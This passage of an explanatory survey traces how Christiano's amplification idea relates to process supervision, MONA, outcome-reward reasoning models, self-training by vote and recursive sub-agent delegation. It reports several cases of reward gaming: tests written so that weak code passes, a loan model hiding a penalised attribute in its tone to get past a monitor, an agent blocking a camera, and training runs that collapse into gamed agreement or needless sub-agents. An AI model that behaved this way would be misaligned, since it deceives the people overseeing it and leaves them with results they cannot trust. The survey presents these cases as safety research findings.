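- **Tests and code:** a Gemini model wrote test cases for a programming problem, with a reward for correct tests, and then wrote code, with a reward for passing them. Under ordinary training, it learned to write correct but trivial tests that poor code could pass. Under MONA, it scored lower on its own tests but did better on high-quality tests that the researchers had held back.
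- **Loans:** the model rewrote a loan application without the applicant's nationality, then decided from the new text alone. In the invented data, nationality always predicted the right decision. A monitor penalized any mention of it. Under ordinary training, the model learned to convey nationality through tone, describing the same finances more negatively for an English applicant than for a Welsh one. Under MONA, changing the nationality did not affect its decisions.
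- **Boxes and a camera:** a simple program on a grid had to push one box into a hole, and a camera ended the game when it saw a box go in. A program that planned far enough ahead blocked the camera with a box and then scored with both. Under MONA, it scored once.

The first two settings show that step-level rewards alone do not remove the problem, since ordinary training used them too. The loan result is weaker evidence about monitors than it first appears, because the penalty for mentioning nationality probably did not cause the model to hide it in the tone. The model still did so in a run where the researchers accidentally rewarded these mentions, and they think it was already disinclined to mention nationality before this training.

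MONA's protection depends on where approval comes from. In another version of the loan test, Farquhar and colleagues had a frozen copy of the model finish each case and used the result as approval. The trained model resumed signalling nationality through tone because the frozen copy responded to that signal. Approval therefore has to reflect whether a plan looks good to the overseer, not how it turned out. *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox* (2026) describes the resulting dilemma for automated science. An overseer who approves experiments for significant results encourages false discoveries, but one who only checks that researchers followed a registered plan may prevent them from discovering anything.

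MONA does not stop a model from cheating within a single step. In the coding test, the model could write code that recognizes each test and returns the expected output. The model could also flatter the overseer or give misleading arguments for a bad step. MONA also does not remove motives that a model acquired in earlier training.

### Whether step rewards cost any capability

An alignment tax is the performance that developers give up by choosing a safer method. Lightman and colleagues concluded that process supervision has a negative tax because their process reward model picked correct answers more often. They did not know how far this would hold outside mathematics.

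Their experiment supports a narrower conclusion. They did not train the model that wrote the solutions on either reward, so they measured how well step labels help to choose among solutions, not what happens when a model learns to satisfy the reward model. The labels also took a lot of human work, whereas a program can check the final answers. The labellers knew the correct final answer, and those in the DeepMind study saw a full reference solution. Both groups could therefore judge an unusual step partly by whether it led toward the correct answer, which nobody could do for a transit plan.

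Farquhar and colleagues acknowledge that MONA will earn less measured reward than ordinary training, almost by definition. If the measure is exact, as in Go, blocking a brilliant move only makes the model play worse. If the measure is faulty, as in the coding test, the model with the lower measured reward may do better work. They did not recommend MONA for the systems of early 2025, because those systems could do only limited harm and developers could still correct bad behaviour when they found it.

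### DeepSeek-R1 and the return to outcomes

In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released a model that had learned to reason mainly from outcome rewards. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) describes an earlier version, R1-Zero, whose reward was the sum of a score for a correct answer and a score for using the required format. During training, R1-Zero's accuracy on the AIME, a mathematics competition, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%.

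For each question, the model wrote 16 answers. The training method subtracted the group's average reward from each answer's reward and divided the result by the group's standard deviation. If four of the 16 answers are correct, and ignoring any reward for format, each correct answer gets +1.73 and each wrong one gets −0.58. Every step in an answer gets the same score, so a faulty step in a correct solution also gets +1.73. A model trained this way can learn surprising but effective steps, like AlphaGo's Move 37, but it can also learn nonsense.

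DeepSeek had tried process reward models and listed three difficulties:

1. It is hard to define a single step in general reasoning.
2. It is hard to tell whether a step is correct. Automatic labels may be unreliable, and human labels are too slow to collect at scale.
3. A model under training learns to exploit the reward model, and retraining the reward model takes more computation and complicates the process.

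DeepSeek still considered process reward models useful for guiding a search and for ranking finished answers, as Lightman and colleagues had done with theirs. It also avoided learned outcome reward models for reasoning tasks, for the reason given in the third point, so its objection was partly to learned judges in general. It didn't need them in mathematics and programming, because programs could check the answers. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) adds that step rewards might have stopped the model from learning to notice and correct its own mistakes, but that outcome rewards may not be enough for subjective tasks such as creative writing.

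### Step rewards in 2026

Researchers have not abandoned step-level rewards, but many no longer get them from people. According to *LeanPRM* (2026), one common method has a model continue from a given step many times and counts how often it reaches the right answer. If six of eight continuations succeed, the step scores 0.75. *Process Rewards with Learned Reliability* (2026) defines the quality of a step accordingly:

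qₜ = P(final answer is correct | x, s₁, ..., sₜ)

This is a process reward only in the sense that each step receives a reward. It measures expected outcomes, so Move 37 could score highly even if nobody understood it. Farquhar and colleagues rule out such rewards in MONA for that reason. *LeanPRM* uses labels from the proof checker Lean to train a model that checks proofs written in ordinary language.

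Step scores now often supplement outcome rewards, which alone give an agent nothing to learn from when it fails every attempt at a task. In *Decision Models Are General-Purpose Process Reward Models* (2026), Fan, Zheng and colleagues have a general-purpose model answer a yes-or-no question about each step and add its scores to the training signal. They report that this works for household tasks and web shopping without any step labels. *Process Reward Informed Tree Rollout for Effective Multi-Turn RL* (2026) uses step scores only to decide where to make further attempts and leaves the reward unchanged. In *PRO-Step* (2026), a reward model for systems that look up documents checks both whether a step is logical and whether the retrieved text supports it.

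DeepSeek's concerns have persisted too. *VeriGate* (2026) warns that models trained directly on step scores can exploit flaws in the reward model, and *Program Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) replaces learned scores with checks by a program. Counting steps can also cause problems. In *ExpRL* (2026), training with step rewards led many solutions to contain at most one marked step, although the paper attributes this mainly to a limit on length. These research papers do not establish how the leading AI companies train their models.

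### What came from amplification

Ought's version of process supervision comes directly from amplification. In its essay, Ought identifies factored cognition as the basic problem in building a process-based system, and gives Christiano and Jonathan Uesato most of the credit for any new ideas. Unlike iterated amplification, Ought's version keeps the parts of the system separate.

The connection between amplification and rewards for correct steps is less direct. Uesato and colleagues present their work as extending several studies of step-by-step training, including the 2018 paper, to ordinary language. They also count training on individual book summaries as process-based. Lightman and colleagues cite Ought's essay for the safety argument but do not cite amplification. Farquhar and colleagues trace MONA's approval reward to Christiano's 2014 proposal for approval-directed agents. In the 2018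 algorithm, too, X learns from what H would answer, not from what the answer later causes.

| Condition | Ought's process-based systems | Rewards for correct steps | MONA |
|---|---|---|---|
| No outside reward or answer key | Met in the tasks Ought had in mind | Not met | Not met in the experiments |
| Human judgement decides how to split and combine | Mostly met | Not met: people mark steps the model chose | Not met: the task fixes the steps |
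| Copies of the current model answer the parts | Optional | Not met | Not met |
| The model trains to give the combined answer directly | Not met | Not met: it learns to write out the steps | Not met |
| The cycle repeats until the model exceeds unaided human ability | Not met | Not met: DeepMind ran five rounds | Not met |

In the step-reward and MONA experiments, the person or model judging a step also worked without the team of copies that helps H in amplification. Uesato and colleagues expected people to need help on harder tasks, such as from amplification or debate. For example, a program can measure how much power a computer chip uses, but judging each decision in its layout takes detailed expert knowledge.

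## Training a model on the results of its own longer reasoning

A language model usually answers better when it can write out its reasoning, or make several attempts and compare them. A developer can then train the model on those better answers, so that the improved model makes the next attempts. This loop resembles the half of Christiano's proposal that most of the methods described so far left out, in which X learns to produce on its own what it previously needed help to produce. A pretrained model loosely imitates a person because it learned from people's writing, so training it on the conclusions of its own long reasoning is a little like asking imitated people to think a problem through and training a new model on what they decide.

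Unlike iterated amplification, the newer loops have no H to split the question and combine the replies. The model attempts the whole question by itself, often many times, and an answer key, a checking program or a vote determines which attempts it is trained on.

### Answer keys and automatic checks

Zelikman, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *STaR*, started with GPT-J, a model with six billion parameters, and about ten examples of written reasoning. They also had thousands of multiple-choice questions with known answers, such as where you put your grapes just before checking out (in a grocery cart). Each round has four steps:

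1. The model writes reasoning and an answer for every question.
2. A program keeps the attempts that reached the known answer.
3. For each question the model got wrong, it sees the correct answer as a hint and tries to write reasoning that leads there. The program then removes the hint, as if the model had found the answer unaided.
4. The original model trains on everything the program kept, and the result starts the next round.

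Without the third step, progress stops once the model can't solve any new questions, because it learns nothing from its failures. But the third step also trains the model to reason backwards from an answer, and nothing checks whether the reasons are good.

After several rounds, the model got 72.5% on a test of common sense, close to the 73.0% of a model 30 times larger that had trained on the answers alone. People get 89%. *EpiCaR* (2026) reports that STaR often makes a model's calibration much worse, so its confidence becomes a poorer guide to whether its answers are right.

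Zelikman and colleagues cite expert iteration as an inspiration. But the expert in Hex improved along with the apprentice, while an answer key stays the same.

Reasoning models such as DeepSeek-R1 learn from the same kind of signal, through reinforcement learning on automatically checked answers. Zelikman and colleagues show that STaR approximates reinforcement learning with a reward of 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. STaR trains only on the correct attempts, while DeepSeek's method also makes wrong attempts less likely. Both are expert iteration in the broad sense, with an outside reward determining what counts as better.

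Much of the amplification here comes from the checker. If a model solves a problem in 25% of independent attempts, 16 attempts will include a correct solution 99% of the time, and the checker will find it. Training then raises the chance that a single attempt succeeds. The model learns nothing from problems it never solves. This helps explain why, according to RLHF Book's *Lecture 5*, this training only became practical with the stronger base models of about 2024.

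Developers still use other signals. Lambert notes in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that reasoning models also get a large amount of training on human feedback. His November 2026 talk, *Pushing Frontiers in Open Language Model Post-Training*, describes modern practice as many rounds in which the model writes new answers and a reward model or another language model scores them.

### One round of training by vote

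In *Large Language Models Can Self-Improve*, Huang, Gu and colleagues (2022) trained PaLM, a Google model with 540 billion parameters, without using known correct answers. They had it answer each training question 32 times.

In one question, a family orders a $10 appetizer and four main courses at $20 each, then tips 20%. A correct attempt adds up the food to get $90, adds an $18 tip and answers $108. A wrong one forgets the appetizer, takes 20% of $80 and answers $96. Suppose that 20 of the 32 attempts give $108, eight give $96 and four give something else. The round then goes like this:

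1. **Sample:** the model writes its 32 attempts.
2. **Vote:** $108 wins with 20 of 32 votes, or 62.5%, and the program discards the other 12 attempts.
3. **Train:** the program turns each of the 20 winners into four training examples, two with the reasoning and two with only the answer. The model trains on these 80 examples, along with those from every other question.

If $96 had received the most votes, the program would have built its examples in the same way. The method therefore works only if the most popular answer is usually right. On the GSM8K mathematics problems, Huang and colleagues found that answers with more votes were more likely to be correct. When the most popular answer was wrong, it tended to have fewer votes, so it contributed fewer examples.

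The table gives PaLM's accuracy on new GSM8K problems.

| How the model answers | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Directly, without written reasoning | 17.9% | 32.2% |
| After one chain of reasoning | 56.5% | 73.5% |
| By vote among several chains | 74.4% | 82.1% |

After training, a single chain of reasoning was nearly as accurate as the vote had been before training. A vote among the trained model's chains was more accurate still, so a second round of training would have started with better examples. Christiano and colleagues saw the same pattern in their toy tasks, where the composite system remained more accurate than X.

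But training mostly improved the model's written reasoning, rather than its ability to answer without it. The trained model got only 32.2% right when it had to answer directly. When Huang and colleagues trained only on answers, as the 2018 algorithm does, direct accuracy was just 23.6%.

The researchers ran a single round of training. Afterwards, the vote worked best at a higher sampling temperature, a setting that makes a model's attempts more varied. They think this is because training had made the attempts more alike. Voting only helps when attempts can disagree, so each round removes some of the variety that the next round needs.

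### How long agreement can stand in for correctness

*Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?* (Shafayat, Tajwar and colleagues, 2025) used the majority vote as the reward in reinforcement learning for hundreds of steps. A mathematics model wrote 32 solutions to each problem and earned a reward of 1 for each that agreed with the majority. At its best, this training about doubled the model's scores on new problems. On two of the three training sets, it did as well as training with the correct answers.

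On the third set, about 17,000 competition-style problems, performance peaked after 400 to 600 steps and then collapsed. The reward kept rising because the model had learned to make its answers agree with each other by writing nearly random text and then giving the same answer to almost every problem. Shafayat and colleagues suggest stopping at the peak, which a developer can find with a small set of problems whose answers are known, but nobody has such a set for the transit comparison.

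He, Zuo and colleagues (2026), in *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?*, worked out why this happens. Let p be the share of attempts that give the majority answer. If training fully optimized for one round's vote, the new share would be

p′ = p·e^(1/β) / (p·e^(1/β) + 1 − p)

where β sets how strongly training holds the model to its previous behaviour. With β = 1, an answer that starts with 40% of the attempts has 64% after one round, 83% after two and 93% after three. Real training moves less far in each step, but in the same direction. Whether the answer is correct appears nowhere in the formula, so the loop strengthens whatever the model already tended to believe.

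He et al. then tested five rewards based on a model's agreement with itself or confidence in its own output. All five improved performance at first but later reduced it. Even with the most stable settings they found, training collapsed after about 1,000 steps. When they trained the model on 25 problems one at a time, its preferred answer switched from wrong to right, or from right to wrong, on only three. Yet training on problems that the model kept getting wrong helped it solve two other problems, which may be part of why these methods work at first.

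Other results depend on the model and how the vote is taken. In *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* (2026), only a model specialized in mathematics stayed stable through long training by vote. *Co-rewarding* (2025) reports steadier results when the vote also covers a reworded version of each question.

*Collective Dynamics of Self-Reinforcement* (2026) traces the collapse to habits that affect every problem, such as a preference for a certain number. The vote rewards such a habit on every problem, but rewards a skill specific to one problem only on that problem. In the paper's experiments, removing the common habit prevented collapse, and restoring it brought the collapse back. Armstrong had worried about a bias shared by all copies of a model, which a vote among them can't correct. According to *Wrong Votes, Right Gradients* (2026), it is still unsettled when training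 without correct answers works.

He and colleagues expect outside checks to last longer, because a compiler or proof checker does not become less reliable as the model improves. But these experiments removed both H and the answer key. In the 2018 experiments, X also trained without an answer key, but an error-free program took H's place. The collapses show that agreement among a model's own attempts is a poor replacement for H, but they do not show that a loop with a competent H would fail.

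### Deep Cogito's models

In April 2025, Deep Cogito, a company in San Francisco, released five language models that it said it had trained by iterated distillation and amplification. *Cogito v1 Preview* (2025) defines amplification as using procedures, usually with more computation, to reach a better solution than the model could otherwise give. A footnote lists chain of thought, checking answers and sampling several responses as similar techniques. Distillation then trains the improvement into the model, and the cycle repeats.

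Deep Cogito calls this an "alignment strategy" that is not limited by the overseer's intelligence. It says the model's abilities come to depend less on the original overseer and more on computation and how well the two steps work. In Christiano's version, a person who gets more help in each round would still determine the answers, but Deep Cogito's description doesn't include such a person.

Deep Cogito's evidence consists of benchmark scores. The largest of the five models, with 70 billion parameters, beat Meta's Llama 3.3 of the same size and the larger Llama 4 Scout. These scores measure ability, and the announcement reports no test of what the models are trying to do. The company also says it used the method in all domains, not only in mathematics and programming. It doesn't explain what picked the better answers where no program could check them, so it is unclear whether the method is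 expert iteration, training by vote, or something else.

Deep Cogito's emphasis changed in later releases. *Cogito v2 Preview* (July 2025) compares the method with AlphaGo and presents distillation as a way to give models better intuition, so that they can anticipate the result of their reasoning without writing it out. Deep Cogito also trained its largest model on a signal for the reasoning itself, and that model's chains of reasoning were 60% shorter than those of a recent version of DeepSeek-R1. Shorter reasoning saves money but may leave less for a reviewer to read. According to a footnote, distilling without the chains of thought is not useful by ordinary methods, which fits Huang and colleagues' results.

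By November, Deep Cogito's *Introducing Cogito v2.1* (2025) said the new model was trained with "process supervision for the reasoning chains" and did not mention iterated amplification or alignment. OpenRouter's *Cogito v2.1 671B*, a reseller's listing, describes the model as trained by self-play with reinforcement learning. *Deep Cogito*, a page in the catalogue LLM Reference, still listed v2.1 as the company's latest dated release in June 2026.

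### Whether amplification alone stalls

Wei Dai, who had asked what the end of Ought's experiments implied, later raised a similar question about language models. It seemed to him that companies mainly improve models with checkable rewards because the models do not reason well enough to improve indefinitely through amplification. He wondered whether the limitation was in language models, in human reasoning (in which case even HCH would never have worked), or in reasoning itself.

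One reply suggested that language models have a fixable deficiency, but that HCH is also limited because thinking can't make up for missing evidence, and looking at the world often takes much less effort than working something out. A transit planner, for example, cannot deduce how many people ride a bus. The same person said that training on checkable rewards already contains much of the loop, since the model takes a long time to figure something out and then learns to do it faster. Another participant answered that this requires good instincts about which ideas to pursue, and that mathematics and code with checkable answers can teach those instincts up to roughly human level, but perhaps not far beyond it. Someone else wanted Dai to describe an actual amplification procedure before comparing the two.

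Gwern had made a more optimistic case in a comment on *Implications of the inference scaling paradigm for AI safety*, part of which Willison (2025) quoted. He argued that more search improves a model's answers quickly but soon stops helping, and that further progress then requires a smarter model to guide the search. He therefore thought that much of the point of o1, OpenAI's first reasoning model, was to produce training data for its successors. If a session eventually reached the right answer, someone could cut out the dead ends and use the rest as a clean training example. He was guessing at OpenAI's plans, and his version of the loop still needs a way to tell which sessions were right.

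Researchers also disagree about how far checkable rewards can take a model. *SeRL* (2025) cites Yue and colleagues for the view that this training teaches a model to do in one attempt what it could already do in many. If it does nothing more, the loop will run out of problems to learn from. The coding company Cognition disagrees that a ceiling is near. In *SWE-1.7*, Pan, Baronio and colleagues (2026) took a model that had already had extensive reinforcement learning and used more of it to raise the model's score on a coding test from 30.1% to 42.3%. Cognition's *Introducing SWE-2* (2026) reports another gain, from 44.2% to 50.0%, with a much larger starting model. These gains are large, but they don't show whether the original models could have solved the same tasks in enough attempts.

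The companies' choice of checkable rewards is weak evidence that amplification stalls, because a company would probably start with them even if amplification worked well. They are precise and take few resources to compute. The collapses under training by vote are better evidence, but only about loops in which a model judges its own output.

### Comparison with the five conditions

| Condition | STaR | Training by vote | Reinforcement learning on checked answers | Deep Cogito |
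|---|---|---|---|---|
| No outside reward or answer key | Not met | Met | Not met | Unclear |
| Human judgement decides how to split and combine | Not met | Not met | Not met | Not met, as described |
| Copies of the current model answer the parts | Not met: each attempt covers the whole question | Not met, for the same reason | Not met, for the same reason | Unclear |
| The model trains to give the combined answer directly | Not met: it learns to write the reasoning | Partly met: half of the examples contain only the answer | Not met | Partly met: a stated aim of the second release |
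| The cycle repeats until the model exceeds unaided human ability | Repeats, but stays below people | Not met: one round in 2022, and collapse in many longer runs | Arguably met in parts of mathematics and programming | Repeats, with no evidence of exceeding people |

Of these methods, only the vote clearly needs no outside reward. Training on checked answers is the only one that has taken models far beyond what most people can do. No person decides how to divide a question or what to make of the replies in any of these methods. People chose the training questions and, in STaR and the 2022 vote, wrote a few examples of reasoning. The model could learn human priorities only from these questions and examples, from its earlier training, or from separate training on human feedback.

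## Agents that delegate to copies of themselves

In one half of Christiano's proposal, H hands parts of a task to copies of X. STaR and its successors left that half out, and agents that delegate restore it. An agent is a language model that works in a loop. It takes an action, such as running a program or opening a web page, reads the result and chooses the next action. Some agents can start sub-agents, each of which gets a subtask and a fresh context and returns only its final report to the agent that started it. If the sub-agents run on the same model and can start sub-agents of their own, the result resembles HCH more closely than any other common practice with language models does.

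Coding agents such as Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex already delegate to sub-agents. According to *Recursive Agent Optimization* (Gandhi, Chakraborty and colleagues, 2026), these agents do so to keep contexts separate, work on several things at once and specialize in particular tools. For a large software change, one sub-agent might look for the cause of a fault while another edits the code. A research agent can divide its work into finding sources, combining them and checking the result. In the paper's comparison, Claude Code, Codex and the Chinese model Kimi K2.5 do not go beyond one level of delegation. Kimi K2.5's developers used reinforcement learning to teach it to run many sub-agents in parallel, but they trained only the agent in charge. They kept the sub-agents on an older version of the model, so the sub-agents were not copies of the current one.

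*Language Model Harnesses can be Compositional Generalizers* (Zhang, Chakraborty and Khattab, 2026) reports that Claude Code and Codex now also let an agent start sub-agents from inside a program it writes. The program can start thousands of sub-agents in a loop, whereas an agent that has to write out each subtask can start only a few. *Recursive Language Models*, by researchers at MIT, presents a method based on starting sub-agents from a program.

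### A prompt the model never reads in full

The method handles inputs that don't fit in a model's context window, or that fit but are long enough to make its answers worse. Suppose a user submits a long list of questions and asks for every pair of entries that meets some condition. The system proceeds as follows:

1. It opens a Python session and stores the entire prompt there as a variable. The main model, called the root, learns how long the text is and how to reach parts of it, and sees at most a short opening passage.
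2. The root writes code to look around, for instance by printing a few lines or searching for a keyword.
3. It writes a loop that cuts the text into batches and calls a model on each one, perhaps to sort the entries into six categories. The replies go into further variables.
4. The system runs this code and shows the root only a shortened version of what it prints. The root then writes more code, here to pair up the entries.
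5. When the root stores a result in a variable named Final, the system returns its contents to the user.

The root therefore never has to read the whole prompt or write out the whole answer, which in one run contained 10,731 pairs. The variables work much like pointers in strong HCH, because the root can send a passage to another model without reading it. But in the experiments the called models could not make calls of their own, whereas HCH allows delegation to any depth.

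The table gives scores out of 100 with GPT-5 as the root.

| Test | What it requires | GPT-5 alone | Summarizing agent | Full method | Without calls to other models |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CodeQA | Answer a question about a body of code | 24.0 | 58.0 | 62.0 | 58.0 |
| BrowseComp-Plus | Combine facts from a few of 1,000 documents | 0.0 | 70.5 | 91.3 | 88.0 |
| OOLONG | Classify nearly every entry in a list and combine the results | 44.0 | 46.0 | 56.5 | 36.0 |
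| OOLONG-Pairs | Compare nearly every pair of entries | 0.1 | 0.1 | 58.0 | 43.9 |

GPT-5 alone scored zero on BrowseComp-Plus because the documents, at 6 to 11 million tokens, did not fit in its context window. The summarizing agent might have done better with a stronger model than GPT-5-nano, which the researchers used for the summaries to save money. They also sent the root model's calls to GPT-5-mini, so GPT-5 was delegating to a weaker model rather than to copies of itself.

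The last column separates the effect of delegation from that of keeping the text in a variable. On BrowseComp-Plus, searching the documents with code alone scored 88.0, compared with 91.3 when the root could also delegate. When Qwen3-Coder, an open-weight model, was the root, removing its ability to call other models raised its CodeQA score from 56 to 66. Delegation mattered more on the two OOLONG tests, because code cannot determine what an entry means. Without calls to a model, the root had to guess from keywords.

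The researchers saw no splits more elaborate than equal chunks and keyword searches, which are close to the fixed rule that Wu and colleagues used for novels. Qwen3-Coder delegated far too much, making thousands of calls on basic tasks until the researchers added a warning to its instructions.

### When the parts depend on one another

Laws are hard to split into chunks because a definition or exception in one section can change the meaning of another. *DAR* (Dou, Jurayj and colleagues, 2026) tested several ways for a model to apply written rules to a case. With all the rules in its prompt, GPT-5.1 got 86.3% of airline baggage problems and 54.3% of tax calculations right. When it worked as a recursive language model, its accuracy fell to 12.5% and 11.4%. The two other models in this comparison also did worst on both tasks when they worked recursively. Recursion did less harm on yes-or-no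 questions about tax law, where GPT-5.1's score fell only from 70.0 to 68.3 and Qwen3-Coder's rose from 59.1 to 69.7.

GPT-5.1 scored 88.9% on baggage and 69.2% on tax when it could search the rules as a file with ordinary command-line tools, so having to look them up did not cause the fall. A more likely cause is that a model given only one provision cannot tell that another overrides it, much as Armstrong's driver could not know how rare the pigeon was. But Dou and colleagues did not analyse these errors, and their set-up may have contributed. They limited each run to ten rounds and 50 calls, and used GPT-5.1 without extended reasoning. The rules also fitted in the prompt, so the method had little to offer. *Recursive Language Models* had already found that the method did slightly worse than answering directly on short inputs, but the gap was much smaller than here.

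### Rewarding an agent for delegating well

Models often make poor use of delegation if nobody has trained them for it. *Trained Agentic Context Management* (2026) explains that neither pretraining nor later training for agent work teaches a model how to split tasks. In the 2018 algorithm, H would have supplied this skill. Gandhi and colleagues' method, Recursive Agent Optimization (RAO), develops it through reinforcement learning instead. One model acts at every node of the tree, and it learns from all of them. The reward at a node is

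R = s + λ × (average s of the node's children)

where s, between 0 and 1, measures success at the node's own subtask, and λ sets the size of a bonus for delegation. A node without children gets no bonus.

Suppose an agent planning a trip to Italy delegates the flights and the hotels, and the hotels sub-agent delegates Rome and Florence. Both of those searches succeed, but the hotels sub-agent combines them into a plan with overlapping dates. The main agent notices and repairs the plan. With λ = 0.4, the rewards are:

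| Node | Own success | Average success of children | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole trip | 1 | 0.5 | 1.2 |
| Flights | 1 | No children | 1.0 |
| Hotels | 0 | 1 | 0.4 |
| Rome | 1 | No children | 1.0 |
| Florence | 1 | No children | 1.0 |

The hotels sub-agent gets some reward for delegating subtasks that succeeded, even though it failed to combine their results. Training then subtracts the main agent's average reward in other attempts at the same task from each sub-agent's reward. If that average is 0.8, the hotels sub-agent gets −0.4 and its two children get +0.2 each, so training discourages the hotels sub-agent's actions and encourages its children's.

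Gandhi and colleagues tested a small model on a crafting game, in which making one item may require making several others first. They set λ to 0 because the model already delegated somewhat. After training on tasks of medium difficulty, the delegating agent solved 88% of hard ones, compared with 20% for a model trained to work alone. The lone agent solved only 48% of hard tasks even with 25 attempts at each, so extra computation does not explain the difference. The delegating agent was also 2.5 times as fast on the hard tasks that both solved, because its sub-agents could work at the same time.

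On web research, also with λ at 0, the delegating agent answered 40% of 50 test questions correctly and the lone agent 24%, a difference of eight questions. The delegating agent took about 18 times as long on questions that both got right. Each search usually depended on the result of the last one, so sub-agents worked in parallel in only 1.6% of delegations, compared with 84% in the crafting game. Gandhi and colleagues did not give the lone agent repeated attempts at these questions, so some of the gain may have come from doing more work rather than from delegating.

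They also tried basing the bonus on the number of subtasks solved instead of the average success. In an instance of Goodhart's law, the model learned to start many sub-agents on easy subtasks it did not need, and its success at the main task collapsed after about 40 training steps.

### Judging the split itself

The average is harder to exploit than the count, but it doesn't measure whether a subtask was worth doing. An agent that delegated nothing except the question of what Italy's capital is would earn the full bonus. Lyu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Evaluating Recursive Agents*, make this objection to RAO, and their method, SERA, adds a separate reward for the split. It depends on the leaves of the tree, the nodes that delegate nothing further:

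reward for a delegation = success of the whole task × (leaves below it / all leaves)

The trip has three leaves: flights, Rome and Florence. Delegating the hotels covers Rome and Florence, so it earns 0.67, while delegating the flights earns 0.33. If the whole plan fails, both earn nothing. This is a crude test of whether a split is good, because the hotels decision earns more even though that sub-agent failed, and an agent that handed its entire task to a single copy would earn the maximum of 1.

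SERA also changes how the model judges each subtask. Before a sub-agent starts, its parent writes a list of weighted success criteria and cannot change them later. The same model then grades the finished work against them. To teach the model to write useful criteria, the researchers run one subtask eight times and have a program or another model decide whether each attempt succeeded. They reward criteria that rank successful attempts above failed ones.

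The table shows the average share of tasks solved in the crafting game and in cooking tasks where several agents share one kitchen.

| Training | Crafting | Shared kitchen |
|---|---|---|
| RAO | 68.9% | 51.9% |
| Untrained criteria | 72.3% | 51.1% |
| Trained criteria | 74.8% | 60.3% |
| Trained criteria and reward for the split | 74.3% | 65.1% |

The reward for the split helped in the kitchen, where one agent may need a knife or stove that another is using, but made no real difference in crafting, where subtasks are mostly independent. Lyu and colleagues tested only one small model in two artificial settings, and they acknowledge that a model might learn to exploit its own grading.

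Zhang and colleagues used a stronger model to work out how to split tasks. They gave Claude Opus 5.5 practice material for each of eight tests and had it propose a program for dividing up the work. Claude then built artificial tasks that the same program could solve. They trained a smaller Qwen model on transcripts of runs that followed these programs. In some transcripts, stored answers replaced real calls, since the aim was to teach the root how to delegate. The Qwen model's average score rose from 46.1 to 58.5, and the share of runs in which it delegated rose from 43% to 97%. This shows that a model can learn good ways to split tasks from another model that can already produce them, at least for families of tasks that the teacher was given practice material for.

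### What recursion adds in theory

Yang, Srebro and Li (2026), in *Recursive Models for Long-Horizon Reasoning*, proved how much a model gains by calling itself. They presented the theorem at ICML, a major machine-learning conference. Let S be the number of tokens the model can attend to at once, and assume that the problem fits within it. Ignoring constant factors, the results are:

- A single chain of thought can carry out computations of about S steps, and none that need much more than S² steps.
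- A model that periodically summarizes its work and clears the rest can solve any problem that needs no more than S units of memory.
- A model that calls itself to a fixed number of levels can do no more than the summarizing model.
- A model that calls itself to any depth can solve every problem that takes up to about 2^S steps.

The proof is much like the one in *Weak HCH accesses EXP*, with each call querying the previous step of the computation. Even in a trillion-step computation, the step number takes only 40 binary digits.

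The theorem limits how much the model has to keep in context, but not how long the work takes. The tree may need as many levels as the computation has steps, and the system may repeat the same calls many times unless it stores earlier answers. The proof also assumes that every call is correct. In an experiment, Yang and colleagues trained small models to search through games of Go on a four-by-four board. The recursive model never had more than 54 tokens in context, compared with up to 16,356 for chain of thought. It reproduced 92% of searches exactly, compared with 73% for chain of thought. On searches longer than those in training, it reproduced 38.5%, compared with 1% for chain of thought.

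Zhang and colleagues, by contrast, say that one level of recursion is as expressive as several. The two claims are compatible because the theorem also assumes that the software managing each call has limited memory. A Python session can store far more than the model's context window, so one level of recursion with a Python session can do more than the theorem allows for one level without it.

### Where these methods came from

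These papers mostly cite work outside amplification. *Recursive Language Models* cites Wu and colleagues' book summaries, but only as an example of a method for one kind of long text, and it cites nothing on amplification, HCH or factored cognition. Gandhi and colleagues place RAO in hierarchical reinforcement learning, and Lyu and colleagues draw on the same field. Wu and colleagues also cited work from this field, Dayan and Hinton's system of high-level and low-level learners. Yang and colleagues trace their theorem to classical computer science, including a 1977 paper by Walter Savitch on machines whose subroutines call themselves. Zhang and colleagues name least-to-most and decomposed prompting among earlier methods for language models.

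The research is therefore linked to Christiano's proposal through one paper on summarizing novels, which is cited for its technique. The commercial products may draw more on the proposal than the research does. OpenAI published the 2018 paper, and Dario Amodei, who co-wrote it, co-founded Anthropic. But this shows only that people at both companies knew the idea.

### Who decides what a good split is

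| Condition | Recursive Language Models | RAO | SERA |
|---|---|---|---|
| No outside reward or answer key | Met in use, since the basic method needs no training | Not met | Not met |
| Human judgement decides how to split and combine | Barely: people suggest strategies in the prompt | Not met | Not met |
| Copies of the current model answer the parts | Partly: GPT-5 called GPT-5-mini | Met | Met |
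| The model trains to give the combined answer directly | Not met | Not met: it learns to delegate better | Not met, for the same reason |
| The cycle repeats until the model exceeds unaided human ability | Not met | Repeats with improved copies, on tasks with known answers | Repeats in the same way |

RAO and SERA come closer to meeting the third condition than Ought's programs or factored decomposition did, because each improvement to the model also improves its sub-agents. But distillation in the 2018 algorithm trains X to do without the tree, whereas these agents are trained to build better trees. *Recursive Language Models* reports training a small model on 1,000 examples from a larger one, but the examples taught it how to write the code and make the calls.

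All three methods differ most clearly from Christiano's on the second condition. In his method, H chooses a subquestion because H understands how the answer would help, and X is supposed to learn what people care about from many such choices. For *Recursive Language Models*, people wrote suggestions such as putting ten documents in each call, and the root decided everything else. In RAO and SERA, a split is good if it leads to high scores, whether or not a person would have thought of it or could explain it.

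Such a standard works for crafting and cooking because a program can check the finished item or meal. The web research experiment used an answer key to grade the answer to the main question and GPT-5-mini to grade the sub-agents' work. A transit plan has no answer key, so another model would have to judge both the whole plan and its parts. An agent trained this way would learn to divide the problem into the questions most likely to get that model's approval.

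## The safety mechanisms proposed for HCH and what became of them

Christiano wanted safeguards for work that nobody can score. He proposed most of them in essays from 2016 onwards, before the paper that set out the training algorithm. Each one targeted a particular way a tree of well-meaning copies could still go wrong. Later systems dropped most of these safeguards, and a few reappeared as ways to get more work out of a model.

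### A person at every node

The simplest safeguard is H's judgement at every split, which is meant to keep the tree from running a search that nobody endorses, like the one the transport office ran. Armstrong noted in *Problems with Amplification/Distillation* that a human takes part in every round of amplification, however capable the model has become. But H', the model trained to imitate H, would make most of the splits, so the safeguard depends on how well H' imitates H.

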